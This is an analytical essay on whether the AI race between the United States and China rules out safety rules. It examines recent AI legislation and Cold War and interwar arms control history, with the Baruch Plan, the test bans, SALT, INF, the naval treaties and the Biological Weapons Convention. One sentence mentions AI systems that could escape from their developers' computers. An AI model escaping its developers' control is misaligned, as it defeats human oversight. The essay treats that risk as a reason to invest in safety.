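| EU duties for frontier models | Adopted | Three governments feared losing ground to American firms |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Delayed | Competitiveness was one stated reason |
| China's generative AI measures | Adopted in weaker form | Beijing wanted to encourage its own developers |

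Safety legislation advanced when the American lead over China was relatively small, the opposite of what we would expect if rivalry were eliminating safety rules. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that China was closer in July 2026, when Illinois adopted audits and the FRONTIER Act reached the House, than it had been for most of 2025. Alarming events probably mattered more than the size of the lead. In the spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of cyberattacks, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the idea to drug approval.

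Lobbying explains some decisions that rivalry with China doesn't. The Trump administration cited the race to argue against state safety laws, but by May 2026 it had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, as Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then. The two policies can be reconciled if, as Nvidia argues, such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But large American technology companies had also asked for both. In the House, by contrast, leaders of both parties supported tighter chip controls in the next defence bill, which would limit Nvidia's sales. Concern about China can therefore lead to more regulation of an American company as well as less.

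Ideology also influenced Trump's order, which singled out Colorado's act because he thought its ban on algorithmic discrimination could make models give false answers. A president worried only about speed would have started with the laws that bind frontier developers.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This broad support for regulation helps explain why the ban on state laws had so few defenders by the end, but it has not yet produced a federal law.

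Defenders of the strict version can still point out that the federal government, not the states, is responsible for competing with China, and it has passed no binding safety law for frontier models. This is their best evidence, but Congress is slow to regulate technology even when no rival is involved. For example, it has never passed a comprehensive privacy law and has left that subject largely to the states.

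In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow there, says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims partly conflict. A halt in training might calm the public but would threaten the other two aims, while removing every rule might please developers but would alarm voters. Disclosure and audits survive more easily because they somewhat reassure the public and burden developers little, perhaps delaying their progress by days, by the estimates given earlier. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

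Mallaby thinks stronger regulation would be straightforward. He wants compulsory federal testing and a power to block dangerous models, much as Amodei proposed in June. Enforcement would be practical because training needs huge, visible data centres. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of political will.

He cites Mythos as an example of the alternative. By his account, the administration first restricted access to the model, then allowed a wider release, and later told Anthropic to withdraw it, while leaving a similar OpenAI model alone. An administration committed to winning the race thus held back a leading American model, and companies had no law they could use to predict what it would do.

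The strict claim that no binding safety rule can survive the race is false, because rules that take developers at least some time to follow have survived in California, Europe and China. Most of these rules are easy to comply with, though, and the two state provisions that would have forbidden risky releases both failed. No legislature has yet adopted a rule that would delay its own leading developers by months, so we can't tell from these laws whether one would survive.

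## How did the United States and the Soviet Union limit nuclear weapons while they competed?

The fourth premise of the race argument is that no agreement could reliably make a rival slow down. The Cold War is the best-known evidence against it, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while each was preparing to destroy the other. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomacy, points out that they reached many of their agreements amid intense distrust and even active conflict. But the agreements limited less than people often think, and the most ambitious proposal failed at the start.

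### Control first or disarmament first?

In September 1944 two senior American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could build an atomic bomb within four years of the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount this warning in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and ask what nuclear history might teach about technologies such as AI. The forecast was about right. The United States first tested a bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead was about 49 months, several times its present lead in AI.

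Early in 1946 a panel guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed giving the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material. The panel thought inspection alone would not be enough. But if only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, any other plant of that kind would be proof of cheating, and nobody would have to guess what its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system broke down.

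Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, kept most of this but added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that once a system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then consider how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto.

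The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey of its resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process before giving up anything important. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe before anyone could check whether Stalin was building a bomb.

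Better drafting of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would probably not have stopped Stalin from building the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser had complained that the Soviet position looked weak. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials did not consider any concession on the main points of their plan either, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. When the UN commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was hopeless because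 the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The episode also fits poorly with the version of the race argument in which a comfortable lead makes restraint possible. The United States had a four-year lead and made a remarkable offer, but its terms let it keep that lead until the end. The Soviet Union preferred to catch up. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

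The agreements that succeeded were much narrower.

| Agreement | Relations at the time | What it limited | How each side checked | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958–61 | Hostile, ending in the Berlin crisis | All nuclear tests | Its own instruments | Production of weapons |
| Hotline, 1963 | Thawing after the Cuban crisis | Nothing | No check needed | Everything |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Thawing after the Cuban crisis | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments outside the other's territory | Underground tests, production of weapons |
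| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Easing, despite the war in Vietnam | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Bombers, warheads per missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Improving after a very tense period | Land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range | Satellites and resident inspectors | Long-range, sea-based and air-launched weapons |
| New START, 2010 | Fairly good, then hostile from 2014 | Deployed long-range weapons | Satellites, shared data and visits | Short-range and stored warheads |

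### A pause without inspectors

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, an American explosion about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and the radiation contributed to the death of a crew member. President Eisenhower was interested in a test ban, but senior Pentagon officials and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, argued that testing kept the United States ahead.

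In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under pressure to respond. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva. They calculated that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year while the governments negotiated a permanent ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all carried out final tests before the talks began.

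The pause in testing had no inspectors and no penalties, yet it lasted almost three years. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a partial ban. They left the leaders to decide, probably at a summit in May, how many inspections to allow and how long to halt small underground tests. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and that chance of an agreement disappeared.

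Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy followed with underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, explained that the United States was ahead and that his country could not let it keep the advantage, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account. A pause tends to preserve the lead that exists when it begins, so the side that is behind has more reason to end it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had also wanted to end the moratorium, and told Kennedy that it delayed new weapons and endangered the country.

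Supporters of the race argument can fairly cite the pause in nuclear testing, because the Soviet Union broke it when it chose, after months of preparation that the Americans had suspected but not proved. But the case is weak evidence that pausing was a mistake. Neither side held a full-scale test for almost three years, and the United States resumed testing underground within days of the Soviet tests.

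### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In October 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the messages that ended the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of renewing work on arms control. In June 1963 they agreed to a hotline, a direct link between the two governments meant to reduce the danger of war by accident or misjudgement. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* links the agreement to the crisis. However, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had already proposed better communications in July 1962, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. After Cuba it accepted a hotline as a separate measure, which was easy because neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

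A test ban was harder, because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They usually asked for 20 visits a year to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. By 1962 the Americans were asking for eight to ten visits, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed, or pretended to believe, that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had accepted that number in an informal talk without an interpreter. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

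A simple calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose a country held five secret tests in a year and inspectors chose among 100 tremors at random. The chance that they would visit at least one of the test sites would be:

- about 67% with 20 visits
- about 41% with ten
- about 14% with three

Inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, so the true chances would be higher. Some American officials thought even an imperfect system would deter cheating, but conservative senators wanted a foolproof one.

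Khrushchev had his own reason to refuse. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". To prove he was not cheating, he would have had to show the Americans how far behind he was. In July 1963 he withdrew even the offer of two or three visits.

The negotiators then turned to tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Air samples revealed fallout, instruments picked up the sound of a blast, and American Vela satellites would soon watch for the flash. Once inspections were no longer at issue, the three powers agreed on a text in only ten days.

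The three signatories of the Limited Test Ban Treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere, which Burr and Montford call an international success for public health. France and China refused to join and kept testing above ground. Underground tests became routine for the superpowers. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs had said that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep America superior. They accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on further testing. The Pentagon began preparing bigger underground tests in August, the month the treaty was signed. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

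Both countries sometimes breached the treaty when their underground tests vented radioactive gas that drifted across borders. The National Security Archive (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticize each other publicly over this. The treaty survived because the breaches gave neither side a military advantage.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told colleagues who feared Soviet cheating that a test ban carried some risk, but that the United States would be in more danger without one, when any country could test freely. Opponents of an agreement often overlook the risk of not signing it.

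### Counting missiles from space

The 1972 agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969, while the United States was fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles, and later to 100. A separate agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these terms.

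Limiting interceptors removed one reason to build more missiles. A country that could stop most incoming missiles might attack first without much fear of retaliation, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the defences.

Neither agreement allowed on-site inspection, but by then both countries had been photographing each other from space for about a decade without publicly discussing it. The first successful American mission flew in August 1960. The CORONA satellites searched large areas, and from 1963 the GAMBIT satellites took detailed pictures of what CORONA had found. Missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to state that the Soviet Union had started no new complexes of intercontinental missiles in the past year, because CORONA would have photographed them. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said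 this confidence had allowed President Nixon to sign, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*.

According to the Department of State's account of the treaty, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons. A joint commission would discuss suspected violations. The two governments could therefore check compliance with satellites they had built for spying, and the Soviet Union did not have to admit the inspectors Khrushchev had feared.

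Checking compliance still cost money. In 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled a new search satellite, HEXAGON, then restored it because the American arms control proposals depended on its photographs. Officials estimated that, in the worst case, monitoring the agreements would mean launching six of each type of photographic satellite a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $144 million. Some of the people who ran the satellites worried that the negotiators expected too much of them.

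Photographs could be used to count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States was then developing MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets, and American negotiators considered a ban on testing them. A missile releases several objects in space during such a test, but American spy satellites also released objects there when they sent film back to Earth in capsules. Colonel Lew Allen, of the agency that ran the satellites, compared the objects' weight, drag, propulsion and time of release, and concluded that none of these differed enough to define a verifiable ban.

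Another officer thought a MIRV test ban would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret tests. Americans today also complain that a democracy would obey rules on AI while its rival cheated.

The agreements did not limit MIRVs. They also left out bombers and the total number of warheads, as Bowdoin College's *tensions thaw* notes. The United States led in MIRVs and used that advantage, but the Soviet Union soon fitted several warheads to its own missiles, which were often larger. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the decision not to limit MIRVs Nixon and Henry Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". They had chosen a temporary lead over a limit that would later have protected the United States.

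### Inspectors inside the bases

Relations were very bad again in the early 1980s, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and as both sides deployed new missiles in Europe. Relations improved quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,500 miles. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692. It was the first nuclear agreement to reduce weapons instead of capping them, according to atomicarchive.com's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

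The treaty also ended four decades of Soviet resistance to foreign inspectors. Inspectors visited missile plants, bases and the sites where each side destroyed its weapons, as FAS's *INF Treaty Mission* describes. Some visits came at short notice, and inspectors watched missile assembly plants around the clock for 13 years, according to the Acronym Institute. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, who led the American inspection agency, recalls that several of his inspectors took shelter from a rainstorm inside an SS-20 missile's canister while checking the missile at a Soviet test range.

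The missiles were mobile, so satellites alone could not have counted them reliably. Abolishing a whole class made checking easier, because even one forbidden missile found after 1991 would have been a violation. The treaty didn't restrict similar missiles on ships and aircraft, or the long-range weapons that made up much of both arsenals. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

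### After New START

The last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range weapons was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of Covid, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 kept them from resuming. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the treaty's limits. Each side then had to rely mainly on its own intelligence. The limits remained in place for almost six years after the last inspection, partly because each side could still use satellites to observe silos, submarines and bombers, though not to count the warheads on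 each missile.

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead limits for another year, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). President Trump wants China to join, but in November China still considered it too early because its arsenal is much smaller.

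American sceptics do not want the old treaty back. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that conditions have changed since 2011 because China has expanded its nuclear forces, which Washington did not expect, and Russia has invaded Ukraine. A limit between two countries is less attractive to both when a third is building freely. A Chinese-American agreement on AI would have the same problem if other countries came close to the frontier.

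### Did the treaties stop the build-up?

They did not stop it for a long time. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimated the stockpiles in *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010*. Their figures, to the nearest thousand, include stored and short-range warheads:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty | 28,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 1972, SALT I and ABM Treaty | 27,000 | 14,000 | 41,000 |
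| 1986, a year before the INF Treaty | 23,000 | 40,000 | 63,000 |

The combined American and Soviet stockpile almost doubled in the 23 years after the first treaty. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, before any treaty capped American missiles, so agreements cannot explain why it stopped growing. Agreements may have kept the totals from rising higher, and the ABM Treaty probably averted a costly contest between missiles and defences, but neither effect can be measured.

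The steep fall in warheads came as the Cold War was ending, and some of it required no treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Neither leader asked for inspections. Today the two countries together have a little over 10,000 warheads.

Cold War arms control did a fair amount to make the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union less dangerous, though the competition itself ended for other reasons. Advocates of AI safety rules mostly hope to make the AI race less dangerous, not to end it, although a limit on the pace of development would need more than that.

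### Safety devices that no treaty required

Both countries also had reasons to make their own weapons safer, whatever the other did. In 1960 visitors from Congress found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered *permissive action links* for American weapons assigned to NATO. These locks prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver tell the history of the locks in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987).

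Accidents were a separate danger. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosives, which a crash or fire can set off. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

In 1968 the United States set a numerical standard for such accidents. If the explosive goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Engineers call a weapon that meets this standard *one-point safe*. Scientists at Los Alamos had studied the problem during the 1958–61 moratorium, in small secret experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. Eisenhower approved the experiments as compatible with the moratorium, so some research on making existing weapons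 safer continued while the tests that produced new ones were halted.

The United States paid for these devices in the middle of an arms race because an accident would probably have killed Americans or their allies. A government also wants to be sure that its own officers cannot start a war without permission. Safety was part of having a usable weapon, and the United States could improve it without a rival's agreement. AI developers have a similar incentive to secure systems that could escape from the developers' own computers.

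American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have good locks on its nuclear weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear of them. In 1971 both governments promised to keep improving their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, and to warn each other at once of an accident that might lead to war.

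The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the difficulty of such help between rivals depends on the technology. A government can share a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, just by announcing it. For more complex devices, experts from both sides have to work closely together, which usually takes years of trust and may expose secrets about the weapons. We don't know how much the American disclosures changed Soviet practice, because Soviet leaders always had their own reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons.

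### When readiness won

The armed forces often resisted safety measures that made weapons slower or less powerful. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in 2004 that the air force had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that a lock could not delay a launch. The air force denied it. During the 1960s, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs flew constant patrols. The patrols ended only in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium.

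The choice of explosive for the Trident II submarine missile is better documented. Designers rejected one that was much less likely to detonate in an accident because it was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. A panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell criticised the missile's safety in a report to Congress in 1990, when the Cold War was nearly over.

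Fallout was the worst case, because officials accepted the harm and hid it. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that atmospheric tests damaged health, although its own studies had raised doubts. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Owners therefore don't always look after safety, even though accidents harm them first. They accepted locks and one-point safety, which took little away from a weapon's performance, but were much slower to give up range or readiness. They were slowest to act on fallout, which mostly harmed people with no say in the programme. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment took similar risks with their own results. Safety measures were possible despite Cold War rivalry, but they did better when they required little sacrifice.

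### Danger or stalemate?

One reading of this record is that fear produced the agreements. The hotline and the test ban followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both said the crisis had made arms control more urgent. This reading supports Amodei's hope that proof of danger could bring rivals together.

On another reading, the two sides accepted limits only where neither expected to win. They failed to agree in 1946, although both had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, because the United States wanted to protect its monopoly and the Soviet Union was determined to break it. In 1961 Khrushchev ended a pause in nuclear testing because the Soviet Union was behind. The 1972 limits came after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, and they exempted MIRVs, where the United States was still ahead.

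Stalemate explains more of the cases, but not all of them. In 1963 the United States had almost seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet both could sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty because it let them keep developing new weapons through underground tests. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States, in good part because its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to end the contest. Fear seems to have led governments to negotiate, while the hope of an advantage and what each side could verify determined what they were willing to give up.

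This is only partly reassuring about AI. Hostile powers can make agreements and keep them for years, so distrust alone does not prove the fourth premise. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no obvious level at which better AI would stop being useful. Aschenbrenner doubted an AI treaty for much the same reason. Washington and Beijing are in a position more like 1946 than 1972 if a few months' lead in superintelligence could be decisive, but the agreements of 1963 and 1972 are the better guide if followers can always catch up, as Arbel and Tokson expect.

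## When has arms control failed, and why is it rare?

Most countries arm without agreed limits most of the time. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that arms control is the exception because it requires coordination and trust, which are scarcest between enemies.

The strategist Colin Gray went further in a 1992 book subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, which the National Institute for Public Policy still draws on. The institute ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals", and complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. Sceptics can cite a ban on poison gas that collapsed in the First World War, a limit on battleships that ended when Japan withdrew, and a ban on biological weapons that the Soviet Union broke on an enormous scale.

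### A gas ban that covered only shells

In 1899, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Their *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound them only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if a country outside the agreement joined either side. It provided for no inspections or penalties.

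French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, within weeks of the outbreak of war. Germany then fired shells filled with chemical irritants, 3,000 at British troops in October and 18,000 at Russian positions the following January, without effect. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas injured or killed 6,000 French troops.

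When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the declaration banned gas only in projectiles. That defense covered the attack at Ypres but not the shells Germany had fired earlier. Britain released chlorine from canisters a few months later. Both sides were soon using gas shells openly, and they had fired 66 million by the end of the war.

Better wording would probably not have saved the ban. Both sides were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and nobody yet knew how little gas would help. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had falsely reported that the French had a poison gas shell, and Scharre and Lamberth think these reports may have helped push Germany into developing its own gas.

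Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the war's dead. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned it again, also without inspections. In the Second World War, the major powers all had large stocks of gas but hardly used them against one another. By then they knew that using gas would bring retaliation in kind without changing the outcome. Japan used gas against China, which had none to retaliate with.

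### Battleships by ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the most powerful weapons of its day. Five countries capped the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and of their aircraft carriers. The treaty's text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these figures:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
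|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty banned new capital ships that exceeded 35,000 tons or carried guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap every capital ship not on an agreed list, including those under construction. In all, the treaty's five signatories were to scrap more than 1.6 million tons, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

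Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one because the treaty also made the American fleet smaller. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought this would reduce the threat to Japanese interests in the Pacific. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases on many of their Pacific islands, and without those bases it would have been harder for them to attack Japan.

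The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches, but it did not limit how many a country could build. Navies therefore competed in building cruisers right up to those limits. Designers had to save weight, and the first two French "treaty cruisers" had almost no armour, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. The Japanese and Italian governments also cheated by building several cruisers that were well over the 10,000 tons they declared.

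In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers too, and the five powers put off replacing old battleships until after 1936. But Japan's government was becoming more militaristic and no longer accepted the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The other powers could not stop it, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

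While the Washington Naval Treaty was in force, its members spent less on large warships, and none of them secretly built a battleship. The treaty did not bring peace, and its members kept competing in other weapons. But it did hold back construction that governments wanted. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. That November Japan started the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

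### The germ weapons programme behind the ban

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

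The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Seven or eight of its plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed near. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up by the government in 1973, which also made vaccines and medicines.

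The expansion had little to do with military need. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes a programme so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which the Soviet Union lagged badly. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

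Distrust of the United States helped him. Soviet security officers told the programme's scientists that the United States was still secretly making germ weapons. Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, but the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had encouraged such suspicions by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that this deception did not cause the Soviet decision, but that it was remarkably foolish while negotiating a ban.

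In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Official Soviet figures gave 66 deaths. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that a later Russian-American investigation counted 68, but the true number is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet secret police, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

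Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the US government said publicly that a germ weapon was the likely cause, but some allies and independent scientists thought its evidence was weak. Foreigners could not visit the city to check. The plant's production moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and the programme continued.

The Soviet biological weapons program was exposed only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet documents to show that Soviet ministers met to prepare further denials after the American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

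Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992 that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79*, 1992). *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) then supplied the scientific proof by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let inspectors into its military laboratories, but talks on how to conduct the inspections failed. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

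The Soviet Union thus violated the convention the whole time it was a member, and other countries took more than ten years after a fatal leak to prove it. This is the sceptics' best case, but it is weaker as evidence that the treaty made the United States less safe, because Nixon had given up the weapons before the treaty existed.

### Why inspections can kill an agreement

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. If two rivals each buy 100 new missiles, neither gains much on the other, and both would have been better off keeping the money. The usual explanation for why they don't agree to forgo the missiles is that each fears the other would cheat in secret.

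*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete. A country could prove that it was not cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. According to the paper, countries refuse because inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy attack, such as where the air defences are weak. An agreement therefore needs inspections that are strict enough to deter cheating, but do not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more from using the information than from keeping the agreement.

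An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose that a secret weapons programme would cost a country 1 unit and have a 20% chance of succeeding within a year. Compared with being caught, success would be worth 30 units and staying honest 10. The programme's expected gain is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The country loses the 10 units from honesty if it succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and is caught. If inspectors catch a failed attempt with probability τ, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) = 2 + 8τ. Cheating is not worthwhile once 2 + 8τ is at least 5, so τ must be at least 37.5%.

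Suppose inspections endanger the inspected country once they are thorough enough to catch more than 60% of failed attempts. The two sides can then agree on any detection rate between 37.5% and 60%. If the danger begins at 30% instead, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

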